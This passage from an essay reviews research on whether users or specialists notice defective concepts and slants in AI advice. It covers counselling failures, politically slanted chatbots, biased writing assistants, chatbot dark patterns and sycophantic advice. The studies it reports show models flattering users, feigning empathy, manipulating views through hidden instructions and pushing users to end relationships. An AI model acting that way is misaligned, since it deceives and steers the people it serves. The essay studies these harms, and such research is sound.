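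Kay and colleagues argue that such misunderstandings get past developers' safety mechanisms and the people who rate outputs during training because they are also common in the surrounding culture. They do not measure how often this happens, but the reasoning is plausible. For example, a rater who smiles for every photograph will see a row of smiling faces as friendly and may not notice anything wrong.

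Kay and colleagues' examples are weaker evidence that specialists are the remedy. A blogger noticed the smiles by comparing the pictures with historical photographs and with places such as Eastern Europe, where people smile less readily. Kay and colleagues also recommend consulting the groups concerned, and they cite a study that found cultural errors in images of South Asia by doing so. The Flint case supports the need for specialists more strongly than their use of it suggests, because residents could see and smell that the water was bad, but it took a laboratory to find the lead.

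### Concepts that pass for common sense

People can also have all the words they need and still miss what is wrong with one of them. Sally Haslanger explains this through ideology, by which she means shared meanings that help keep an unjust arrangement going, whether or not anyone intends it. Her 2007 essay centers on a quarrel between a mother and her seventh-grade daughter, who wants to wear a crop-top because crop-tops are cute. At the girl's school this is in a sense true, because girls who wear them are admired and girls who wear tracksuits are considered dorks. The daughter uses "cute" correctly and has plenty of evidence for her claim. Her mother objects to the whole standard, but the girl can answer that her mother doesn't know what is cute.

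People can make a defective concept look accurate by treating one another according to it. Among friends who exchange phone passcodes as proof of love, refusing to share one suggests guilt, so a woman who refuses will find that people suspect her. If an assistant tells her that openness builds trust, the advice will fit everything she has seen.

Podosky (2021), in *Barriers to Change, Possibilities for Resistance*, a thesis on how new concepts take hold, also says that people are often unaware of the concepts behind oppressive practices. In one of his examples, animal advocates say that the word "food" hides the moral standing of the animals it covers, yet calling lamb "food" is correct English. Podosky adds that arguments about what a word should mean are often unequal, and that the more powerful speaker tends to win, which preserves the existing usage. A lone user who thinks a word is wrong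 may therefore be talked out of that view.

But if ideology blinds a whole society, it also blinds the specialists who grew up there, and their training may have added other blind spots. The psychiatrists who classified homosexuality as an illness, for example, were highly trained. Haslanger's theory gives a good reason to distrust common sense about concepts, but it doesn't by itself show that professional education helps.

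### Time, training and distinctions

Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers can have expertise in ethics in "Moral Experts", a short 1972 paper. He was answering philosophers such as C. D. Broad, who had denied that moral philosophers know anything special about right and wrong. Singer argued that because society's moral code is imperfect and open to dispute, anyone who wants to decide well has to gather facts, work out how they bear on a moral view, and watch for their own bias. He thought philosophers had some advantages at this: their training helps them spot bad inferences, their study of moral concepts makes them less likely to get confused, and they can think about moral questions full-time, while most people have other jobs.

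A specialist's familiarity with concepts matters most for detecting these defects. "Boundary" can mean a limit on how others may treat a person, or a rule that person sets for how someone else should live. A boyfriend who says that his boundary is "no texting other men" is using the second meaning, but the word still sounds as respectable as it does in the first. Someone used to looking for ambiguities will ask which meaning applies when an assistant recommends that a couple "respect each other's boundaries". His girlfriend may feel that the advice is unfair without being able to say why.

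Singer's argument is weaker on whether anyone can identify the experts. A chess player proves her skill by winning, but people who disagree about what counts as abuse will also disagree about who judges it well. Skill in argument isn't enough, since a philosopher may reason flawlessly from a bad definition of abuse, such as one that leaves out surveillance. Singer's expert also needs facts, and someone who has worked in a women's refuge will usually know far more than a philosopher about what happens after a woman asks a controlling man for privacy.

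### Fifteen faults in AI counselling

The most detailed review of AI counselling, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), draws on practitioners' knowledge of this kind. The study followed seven peer counsellors from an online support platform for 18 months. The counsellors were trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to re-examine unhelpful thoughts, and they wrote instructions to make language models follow it. They tested these instructions in 110 sessions, acting as the clients, and discussed what they saw in 60 group meetings.

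The researchers also built 27 simulated sessions from published transcripts of human counselling. They gave a model the conversation up to a client's message and had it write the next reply. Three licensed clinical psychologists independently reviewed these sessions for ethical violations and possible harm. The researchers used both sources to identify 15 faults, which they matched to professional standards, mainly those of the American Psychological Association.

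| Theme | Faults |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid use of one method; dismissal of the user's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Overlong replies that crowd out the user; imposed solutions; validation of unhealthy beliefs; gaslighting, such as wrongly telling users that they cause their own problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand" from a system with no self; posing as a companion |
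| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Greater risk for users who know too little to correct the system; poor handling of crises; failure to recognise its limits and refer users on; breaking off when a topic is sensitive |

Several of these are concept-level defects. The models kept classifying quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a CBT term for seeing things as all good or all bad. A client who had just learned the term would have had trouble telling that it didn't fit. A message describing shame about a ritual in a minority faith triggered a warning about extremism. In another session, the model recast a user's distress over a conflict with family values as a problem of independence and personal boundaries, though "boundary" can evidently be the wrong word for a family's expectations, as it can for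 a boyfriend's surveillance.

The study by Iftikhar and colleagues included no untrained users, so it cannot show whether ordinary users would have noticed the faults. The clients in the transcripts had been talking to human counsellors and never saw the models' replies. One peer counsellor claimed to know enough to correct a model when it went wrong, and the researchers infer that people without such knowledge would be more exposed, which is reasonable but untested. Most of the evidence about bias came from the peer counsellors' own sessions, which suggests that people with moderate training can discover a good deal by using the system themselves. The study tested early models, up to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.

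### What lay raters missed

A newer study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), did compare lay and clinical judgement. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They scored the replies on nine behaviours, which they grouped as soothing, reframing and endorsing. A reply endorses when it accepts the user's account of what caused the trouble or who is to blame. The friend persona endorsed more and reframed less than the default, and the therapist persona did the opposite.

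When two clinically trained raters agreed that a reply endorsed the user's framing, a majority vote of lay raters detected it 60 percent of the time. The lay vote correctly passed 86 percent of replies without the behaviour. At these rates, if 30 replies in 100 endorsed the user's framing, lay raters would catch 18 of them, miss 12 and wrongly flag about 10 others. The study's title is too strong, because lay raters detected the behaviour more often than not, but a company relying on them would still miss many cases.

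Chi and colleagues measured something close to sycophancy, and endorsing a user's framing is not always a fault. If a woman blames her boyfriend for reading her messages every night, a good reply should agree with her. The lay raters were also reading strangers' posts, so they lacked the knowledge of the situation that the case for ordinary users relies on. Two language models using the same scoring guide agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters, which complicates the case for specialists. A clinical psychologist had helped develop the guide, so expertise may matter more for deciding what to look for than for scoring each reply.

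In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) had 31 professionals and 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 assess answers to young people's mental health questions. Each question had one answer written by a professional and one generated by GPT-4 in 2023, and the participants didn't know which was which. In their written comments, 84 percent of the professionals and 49 percent of the young people reported a problem with at least one answer.

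Four of the 31 professionals (13 percent), against 2 percent of the young people, objected that ChatGPT's answers brought in medical diagnoses. One wrote that an answer "pathologizes the sender". Such an answer stretches the concept of illness to cover ordinary distress. But four people is a small number, and the two groups' numerical ratings did not differ significantly once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

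Many of the professionals' other complaints were that an answer was too long or too difficult for its readers. Sixty-one percent of the professionals raised such problems, compared with 16 percent of the young people, the intended readers. The professionals may have been thinking of someone more distressed than a pupil in a classroom. If they were not, the young people are the better judges of what they find hard to read.

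### How sexual harassment got its name

In Fricker's own example, the people affected supplied the missing concept, not experts. Wood took her story to Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell and whose students had told her about similar experiences. In 1975 a group of eight met to plan a public meeting and tried out names for what had happened to them. They rejected "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" because they wanted a term that also covered subtle, persistent behaviour, until someone suggested "harassment". They had arrived at the concept by comparing experiences that each had previously taken for a private misfortune.

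Specialists did much of the later work. The lawyer Catharine MacKinnon argued in a 1979 book that sexual harassment was a form of sex discrimination, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court agreed that it could be. A woman in Wood's position could then sue as well as describe what had happened to her. Farley fits partly on both sides, since she taught the subject and was also a member of the group.

Kay and colleagues point out that Black feminist scholars explored similar ideas before Fricker. One of them, Patricia Hill Collins, stressed the knowledge that Black women gain from their own lives and pass on through relationships and community. On this account, a group can produce the concepts it needs without relying on a profession.

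Another of Fricker's examples favours specialists more. Wendy Sanford, a young American mother, blamed herself for her misery after giving birth until she heard other women discuss postpartum depression at a workshop. Doctors had described depression after childbirth long before, but she had not heard of it. An assistant that applied medical knowledge well could have told her about it sooner.

### Correcting people for their own good

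Suppose specialists decide that an assistant should call nightly phone-checking "abuse", and the company adopts the change. Millions of people will then see an adviser they trust use the word that way, and few will know that anyone chose this meaning. Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. Judges do this when they keep a defendant's past convictions from a jury that might give them too much weight. Critics object that adults are entitled to think with their own concepts, and that a company has much less authority over its users than a court has over jurors. Kay and colleagues also worry that developers will impose the dominant group's view on users as if it were objective.

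Defenders of specialist review reply that an assistant has to use some concept, and that continuing to say "boundary issue" also shapes what people believe. This is true, and it means someone has to choose the concept, but it doesn't show that specialists should.

A better reply would make the choice explicit. The assistant could tell the woman that many counsellors would call her boyfriend's behaviour controlling, explain why, add that some people keep the word "abuse" for a pattern that causes fear, and leave the judgement to her. This answer is longer, though, and a frightened person may take in only the first line.

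Specialists can also detect a defect without having the right to correct it, just as an auditor can report a fault and leave the decision to others. The charge of paternalism mostly concerns what happens after detection, so it does little to show that users can find the defects themselves. The charge becomes more serious when specialists explain away disagreement as ideology. If they treat a user's objection only as proof of how deeply the old concept has taken hold, nothing she says can change the outcome, and consulting her is pointless. Specialists can avoid this by giving reasons she can check, such as what happened to other women who tried to talk it over with a partner like hers.

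### Which specialists

Clinicians tend to ask how an answer will affect the person reading it, and their codes of conduct set out what to look for. In *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) drew 106 principles from five Chinese laws and professional codes and turned them into 1,058 test scenarios. A simulated user then put pressure on nine models for up to 15 turns, and another language model judged the replies. GPT-5.5 broke a principle in 7.5 percent of its first replies and in 31 percent of the full conversations. The simulated user was searching for weaknesses, so these rates don't show how often the model would break a principle in ordinary use.

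Wang and colleagues illustrate one violation with a model that, after repeated pleading, recommends that the user end a relationship. The model is at fault because it takes the decision away from the user. By this standard, an assistant that told the woman with the phone to leave her boyfriend would have failed her, even if it had correctly called his behaviour abuse. A reviewer who checked only whether "abuse" was the right word would have passed the answer.

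Closely related professions can also differ. In *From promise to practice*, child and adolescent psychiatrists rated ChatGPT-4o 3.69 on average as a therapist for patients, while psychologists gave it a roughly neutral 3.20. Members of the same profession differ too. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), licensed clinicians rated the same simulated conversation differently 57 percent of the time.

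A sociologist would look less at any single conversation than at who gets called controlling and who gets called worried across thousands of couples. Si and colleagues found a fault of this kind, a gap between male and female narrators, which a clinician could miss when reading replies one at a time. A philosopher might think both approaches skip a step. Before counting how often the assistant says "abuse", she would ask whether its replies rely on an unstated choice between a definition that requires fear and one that requires only monitoring without consent. Clinicians who have worked for years with one professional definition may no longer notice that there is a choice.

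A company that hires only clinicians as evaluators will learn a lot about how its assistant handles distressed users, but much less about whether the assistant judges men and women by the same standard.

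## Whether users notice that a framing is moving them

A user can notice a bad framing and still be swayed by it. To study this, researchers give people an AI system with a deliberate slant, measure how much their views or choices change, and ask whether they noticed anything. Most of these experiments concern public controversies, and the slant usually comes from which considerations the system raises. This kind of framing is closer to a defective concept than a false statement would be, but the experimenters were not trying to change the meaning of a word.

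### Two tasks with a slanted chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, made liberal, conservative or neutral by hidden instructions. They did not tell participants that a model might be biased. To check that the instructions worked, they gave all three versions a standard political questionnaire. The neutral version gave no stance on 76 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for the conservative version and none for the liberal one.

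In the first task, participants rated their support for two obscure policies, chatted with the model to learn more, and rated the policies again. One was the kind conservatives usually favour, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other was the kind liberals favour, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. Most people used the model like a search engine. Four-fifths began by asking what the policy was, and only about 6 percent asked for the model's opinion.

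Their views moved anyway. Compared with the neutral model, the liberal model lowered both parties' support for the conservative-backed policies, and the conservative model raised Democrats' support for them. The conservative model also lowered both parties' support for the liberal-backed policies. The other three comparisons showed no significant effect, perhaps because views had little room to move further. Republicans already favoured the conservative policies, and the neutral model had also moved people towards the liberal ones.

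In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

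One Democrat first gave education 30 percent of the funds, and the model recommended prioritizing public safety and veterans. The participant objected that schools were already underfunded and asked for more reasons. After the model gave some, the participant added the high suicide rate among veterans and moved ten points from education to veterans. That suicide rate is a good reason to spend money on veterans, so it is hard to say that the participant made a mistake, but the worry is that someone else chose which good reasons came up.

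### What the 54 percent means

After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the model had been biased. Of those who had used a slanted model, 54 percent in each party answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes".

The 54 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people said the same of the neutral model. If a fifth of them did, many users of the slanted models had detected something real, but if half did, the figure would reflect little more than a general suspicion of AI. Fisher and colleagues left false alarms out of this analysis. The question was also direct, and someone who answers "likely yes" to a researcher may not have had the thought during the chat.

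Fisher and colleagues found that, in both tasks, people who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not, but they warn that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Only about a hundred people noticed the bias, and the researchers had chosen the sample size for the main comparison. They also measured noticing after the chat. Bias is easier to notice when a model pushes hard, so the people who noticed may have been those under the most pressure, which would hide any protection that noticing gave them.

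Another difficulty is that the statistical model used a single term for noticing across both slants. If noticing protected people, it would have left users of the liberal model further to the right than they would otherwise have been, and users of the conservative model further to the left, so the two effects could cancel out in a single term. The liberal-backed policies give a better test, since only the conservative model had moved people there. On those policies, the term was −0.31 for Democrats and −0.02 for Republicans, neither distinguishable from zero, while the effect of the conservative model was about 1.5 on the same scale. This is some evidence against noticing making people immune, but it doesn't rule out modest protection.

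The experiment measured only immediate effects, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Newer models might make a slant harder to notice, or they might be less likely to adopt one.

### Same rhetoric, different considerations

Fisher and colleagues also examined how the models in the budget task influenced people. They had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in each conversation, such as repetition and appeals to authority, and the aspects of the issue that the conversation stressed. Humans checked 5 percent of the labels and found about 95 percent of those accurate.

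They then compared the three models with a chi-square test, which measures how far counts depart from what would be expected if the groups were alike. For the aspects the models stressed, the statistic was 86.34, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The liberal model differed from the neutral one mostly in talking about fairness and economics, and the conservative model differed mostly in talking about security, health and safety, and the merits of policies. For persuasion techniques, the statistic was 24.5, with a p-value of .07, just above the usual threshold of .05. The models may have differed in technique too, but a second analysis with another list of techniques also found no significant difference.

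The models' replies used much the same style of argument, so watching for pushy rhetoric would not have helped a user see the slant. To see it, a user had to think of considerations that the reply left out.

In at least one conversation, the slant affected how the model used the concept of fairness. A Democrat who had given each service 25 percent asked the liberal model whether equal shares were a good approach. It replied that they "may seem fair on the surface" but do not always address underlying disparities. The participant thanked the model for its help and ended up giving education and welfare 35 percent each and public safety 10. Some people think that fairness means equal shares, and others that it means giving more where the need is greater. The reply treated the first view as only seeming fair and the second as correct. The answer that said ending the death penalty "promotes fairness"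 has the same defect.

### Suggestions that finish the sentence

An assistant can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that was set up to favour one side and suggested ways to continue their text. Another 500 people judged the posts. Writers with a slanted assistant expressed more support for the side it favoured, and their own answers in a later survey shifted the same way. Fisher and colleagues put the effect on expressed views at about half a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered medium-sized.

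In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about issues such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI writing assistant's position, and most did not notice that the assistant was biased or that it had influenced them. According to The Transmitter, most described its suggestions as "reasonable and balanced".

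Fewer than half noticed, compared with 54 percent in the chatbot experiment. The figures come from different questions and are not strictly comparable, but a lower rate for writing assistants would make sense. A chatbot's reply sets out a position that the user can assess as a whole, whereas an autocomplete suggestion may be only half a sentence long.

The suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that users in effect write the slanted view themselves, and that putting a view into words can change what a person thinks. If this is right, people may be worse at resisting a framing they helped write than one they only read. The woman with the phone would then be more at risk when an assistant helps her write a message to her boyfriend than when it answers her question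 about him.

The researchers told some participants before the task that the assistant would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. This is stronger evidence about resistance than the chatbot experiment because the researchers controlled who received a warning, while the chatbot experiment could only compare people who happened to notice with people who did not.

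A user who has been warned that an assistant is slanted may still not notice the slant. She has to work out which suggestions are affected, and if each one looks reasonable, she may decide that the warning doesn't apply to her. Many assistants already carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but a user can't learn from it which particular word, such as "boundary", to worry about.

### Control over sentences, but not over topics

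In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated why people miss this influence. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then immediately played back a recording of each session and asked what the person had been thinking at particular moments. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment.

The assistant offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, which is when people usually work out what to say next. Writers began judging whether they agreed with the suggested sentence instead of working out what they thought, and their standard for agreement was low. One writer had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Users could easily accept the framing "a boundary issue" for the same reason.

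Writers felt in control throughout because they could edit or delete anything. One said the assistant had not influenced them, since they had rejected some of its suggestions. But writers could not control which suggestions the assistant offered. In the larger set of sessions, people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The suggested topics still predicted what people wrote about after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted from the assistant, so people were also developing its topics in their own words.

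A few writers did notice the slant. One thought the assistant was "skewed in its agenda" and began to argue against it. But this writer, and another who pushed back, still wrote about the points the assistant had raised. Similarly, the woman with the phone might reject the suggestion that she and her boyfriend have a boundary issue and tell him that he is the one who doesn't respect boundaries. She would be disagreeing with the assistant about who is at fault but still using its word for the problem, and he could reply that he has boundaries too.

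Nineteen interviews cannot show how often this happens, but they offer a plausible explanation of how people can judge every sentence carefully and still miss the influence. The pattern of topics in the larger dataset supports this explanation.

### Manipulation that looks like good service

How often users recognise a fault depends heavily on what it looks like. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied "dark patterns", a web design term for features that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. They interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one side by side, and said whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

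Thirty-one of the 34 objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and the same number objected to unsolicited product recommendations. Twenty-nine noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Far fewer saw anything wrong with an overlong reply (19), excessive flattery (17) or a reply that concealed its sources (15).

Shi and colleagues give conflicting figures for how often participants recognised the manipulation. Participants did so in 310 of 374 comparisons (83 percent), but the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 behaviours (68 percent). When someone saw nothing manipulative, the interviewer explained the tactic, so the higher figure may include people who agreed only after the explanation. That would also explain why a later count has 25 people recognising the flattery rather than 17. The lower figure is probably the better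 guide to what people noticed on their own.

Participants often mistook the behaviours they missed for ordinary help, seeing padding as thoroughness and flattery as politeness. In one scenario, a user reports having stopped taking medication and waking up to a "true self", and the manipulative reply praises the user's courage. One participant called this reply "heart-warming". She wondered whether stopping might be a mistake only after reading the neutral reply, which recommended talking to a healthcare provider, and then she felt deceived.

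This scenario resembles a concept-level defect more than the others do. The reply accepts the user's description of stopping treatment as an awakening, and the rest of the reply follows from that. A participant who thinks an assistant should be kind has no reason to object, because the reply is kind, as is calling something "a boundary issue."

Some participants noticed a problem but did not identify it as manipulation. One man said that a chatbot's sudden personal question had crossed a line and made him uncomfortable. Others recognised the manipulation and still preferred the manipulative reply, which happened in 57 of the 310 cases of recognition, or 18 percent. Eight of the 25 who recognised flattery preferred the reply that contained it, as did seven of the 27 who recognised a political slant, but only one of the 31 who recognised product recommendations. People who knowingly choose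 flattery have detected it, but their choice is a reason to be careful about using satisfaction ratings to measure harm.

As in the study of political slant, the format probably made faults easier to notice than in ordinary use. The participants were also young and familiar with chatbots, though knowledge of AI may matter less than one would expect. Shi and colleagues found no clear link between recognition and how well people thought they understood AI. Fisher and colleagues recommend educating users about AI, but their evidence is mostly one significant result, among Democrats on the conservative-backed policies.

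### Teaching readers to find loaded words

If users miss faults that look normal, showing them where to look might help. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, Hinterreiter (2026) tested six aids for spotting loaded wording, such as "curdling economy", in news. The 214 American participants first read a short explanation of such wording, with examples. They then read nine statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Most participants had one of the aids for this step, while a control group had none. Everyone then read six statements about abortion without any aid and clicked on the words that seemed biased. The experiment therefore tested what people had learned from an aid, not how well they did while using it.

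The researchers compared readers' clicks with a list of loaded words that three annotators had agreed on after discussing their disagreements. The table gives two scores. F1 combines the share of listed words that a reader found with the share of the reader's clicks that were on the list, and a perfect score is 1. The d′ score measures how well readers told loaded words from the rest, adjusted for how freely they clicked, and guessing would score 0.

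| Aid in the first phase | What it displayed | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Bar | Share of loaded words | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Political scale | The news outlet's leaning | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment scale | Mix of positive, negative and neutral feeling | 0.47 | 1.08 |
| Trust score | Shields based on the outlet's leaning and the share of loaded words | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Highlights | The loaded words themselves | 0.51 | 1.28 |
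| Gauge | Share of loaded words, labelled low, medium or high | 0.53 | 1.20 |

Readers who had seen no aid found 25 percent of the loaded words, and 77 percent of their clicks were correct. In a text with 100 loaded words, they would find about 25 and wrongly mark seven or eight others. Readers who had seen highlights found 37 percent, and 82 percent of their clicks were correct, so they would find 12 more loaded words and wrongly mark hardly any more. Readers who had seen the gauge found 38 percent, but 76 percent of their clicks were correct, so they would wrongly mark about 12. The gauge seems to have led people to mark more words without making them much better at choosing them.

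Only the highlights reliably improved both scores. The gauge reliably improved only F1, and the other four aids reliably improved neither, although the study was slightly too small to rule out modest benefits. An aid can also wrongly reassure people. Readers who saw the plain bar rated the statements as less biased than the control group did, perhaps because they took a mostly empty bar to mean that a statement was unbiased.

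Both liberals and conservatives were worse at finding loaded words in statements that matched their own politics, and the loss, measured by d′, was about as large as the gain from highlights. A user who already half believes that she and her boyfriend just need to communicate better may be least able to notice what is wrong with "boundary issue".

Readers also tended to see bias where they saw emotion (their ratings of the two had a strong correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect). Looking for emotion is a sensible way to find words such as "curdling", but it misses defective words that are milder than the facts call for. Someone would also have to decide which words a highlighting tool for AI advice should mark, and a tool that marked "boundary" would flag a lot of good advice.

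### What noticing is worth

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that users can protect themselves, but weaker evidence against the idea that they can alert others. The argument from large numbers requires only a small share of users to notice a defect and report it. If half the users of a slanted chatbot call it biased when asked, at least a few would probably do so unprompted. However, a defective concept in a kind and fluent reply is more like flattery than a sales pitch, so the share who notice it will probably be at the low end.

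Diagnosis looks harder for lay users. After a lesson with examples, unaided readers found only a quarter of the loaded words in short texts that they knew might contain some. The researchers also excluded 12 people who had called statements biased without marking any words in them. Some may not have been trying, but others may have sensed a slant they couldn't locate. Finding a loaded word should also be easier than explaining how a concept is too narrow, because the word appears in the text.

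General warnings failed to help users resist a slanted framing, and nobody has shown that noticing the slant helps. These findings don't directly support using specialists, because none of the experiments tested whether a social worker using the same assistant would resist any better. A specialist's advantage may come mainly from her position as a reviewer. She reads the answer about the phone without having to decide what to say to the man who took it, so she can report a defect before anyone acts on it, even if the answer would have swayed her in the user's place.

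The most useful study still missing would test warnings that name the fault. Researchers could give people an answer that calls nightly phone-checking "a boundary issue" and randomly add nothing, a general warning about bias, or a note explaining that the phrase treats one person's conduct as a shared problem. Another group would get a sound answer, to show how often people object when nothing is wrong and what they would choose with better advice. If people who read the specific note made choices similar to that group's, such notes would protect users even though vague suspicion does not, and it would be worth paying specialists to write them. If people still planned a calm talk after reading the note, developers would have to correct the concept before users saw the answer.

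## Whether user approval registers the harm

Developers seldom learn what a user noticed about an answer. They mostly see ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies, which record only whether the user liked the answer. Some of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed recognised a reply as manipulative and still preferred it. So even if users notice more defects than the experiments on slant suggest, their ratings may not show it.

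Ratings also help shape later versions of an assistant. Developers commonly use people's choices between replies to train a preference model, a second system that predicts which reply people would favour. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with that model. If users like hearing that nightly phone-checking is "a boundary issue", perhaps because it is a relief, this process could make assistants use the phrase more often.

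### Asking Claude for a verdict

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models read the conversations. One model screened out plainly irrelevant ones, such as requests to fix code, and a stronger model rated the remaining 110,000 for signs that the assistant might be displacing the user's judgement. On a test set of 50 conversations, the stronger model matched a human's severity rating about three-quarters of the time.

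One rating was for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users hand moral judgements over to the assistant, so that the assistant's values could override their own. The scale runs from none, where the assistant helps people work out what they value, through moderate, where they regularly rely on it to decide what is right and wrong, to severe, where they systematically outsource moral judgement and make remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

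Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential to distort the user's moral judgements, factual beliefs or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

In one group of severe cases, users asked questions such as "is this manipulation" about their romantic partners over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. The assistant called the partners "toxic", "narcissistic", "manipulative" or "abusive" and told users to leave or block them. Users accepted these verdicts and ended relationships because of them. This description comes from a model's summary of many conversations, and Sharma and colleagues warn that such summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

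All four labels are value-laden concepts applied to someone who isn't there to answer. The measure tracks how far users delegate their judgement, but doesn't show whether the assistant applied the concepts well. A woman whose partner has isolated her for years might ask thirty times whether this is abuse, and an assistant that correctly said yes each time could get a high score. A single reply that called the isolation "a boundary issue" would probably get a low score, even though it applied a worse concept. The study is therefore better evidence about when a defective concept would be most dangerous, which is when the user has stopped checking the assistant's verdicts.

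The scoring guide also tries to separate factual claims from moral ones, which is hard with words like "narcissist". It treats "you're a narcissist" as factual and "you're selfish" as moral, and scores them separately. Yet the summary of moral verdicts includes "narcissistic" as a label, and Sharma and colleagues accept that a judgement of character can be either factual or moral. People use "narcissist" both as a clinical term and as an insult, so a user who hears it from an assistant may think a diagnosis supports the insult.

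### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample average. This held for distortion of moral judgements, of factual beliefs and of actions. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it doesn't arise simply because people mark down code that fails to run.

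The comparison can't show that people like an answer more because it takes over their moral judgement. People who treat an assistant as an authority may give higher ratings in general, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked for their own view. Whatever the cause, a developer who looked for this harm only in conversations with a thumbs-down would find fewer cases than one who picked rated conversations at random.

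However, approval was well below average when a distorted value judgement or action had visibly taken effect. In the larger sample, the distorted actions included sending partners and relatives messages that the assistant had drafted. Some users later said "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". On the face of it, users do rate an assistant lower once its advice has hurt them.

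The researchers identified these cases partly by users' regret. A distorted value judgement counted as having taken effect only if a user adopted a moral stance from the assistant and later disowned it or expressed regret or discomfort about it. The definition for actions had a similar requirement. People who tell an assistant that they regret its advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, so the definition itself accounts for some of the low approval. A user who accepted that her partner was "toxic", left him and never doubted that judgement would not count, even if the assistant had been wrong about him.

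For factual beliefs, a conversation counted if the user had clearly come to believe something false because of the assistant, whether or not they regretted it. Most of these users went on believing it. Approval for these conversations was above average. It seems that ratings fall when users realise an assistant has misled them, and can stay high when they don't.

The evidence on distorted value judgements is also limited. Sharma and colleagues found no case in the 1.5 million conversations where such a distortion had taken effect, and they could not find a true example to check the label against while developing it. They caution that harm may still have occurred, because people who regret a decision may never return to the chat to say so. The woman with the phone might rate the advice on the night she reads it, then talk to her boyfriend at the weekend. If the talk goes badly, her thumbs-up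 will still be on record. Her boyfriend has no way to rate the answer, even if it wrongly called him toxic.

Users' high ratings of replies that take over their judgement need not carry over fully into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest did not make such replies much more or much less common. The model therefore favoured them less strongly than user ratings would suggest, but did not filter them out.

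### Advice that takes the user's side

An experiment can separate the effect of an answer from the kind of person who asks for it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about personal conflicts. They gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the forum had voted that the poster was at fault. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

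In the first experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel of this kind and imagined themselves as the person seeking advice. The researchers randomly gave them either a reply that supported that person's actions or one that agreed with the forum. On seven-point scales, those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right and about one and a half points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

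In the second experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Those who talked with a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right, and about half a point lower on willingness to make amends, than those who talked with a less agreeable model.

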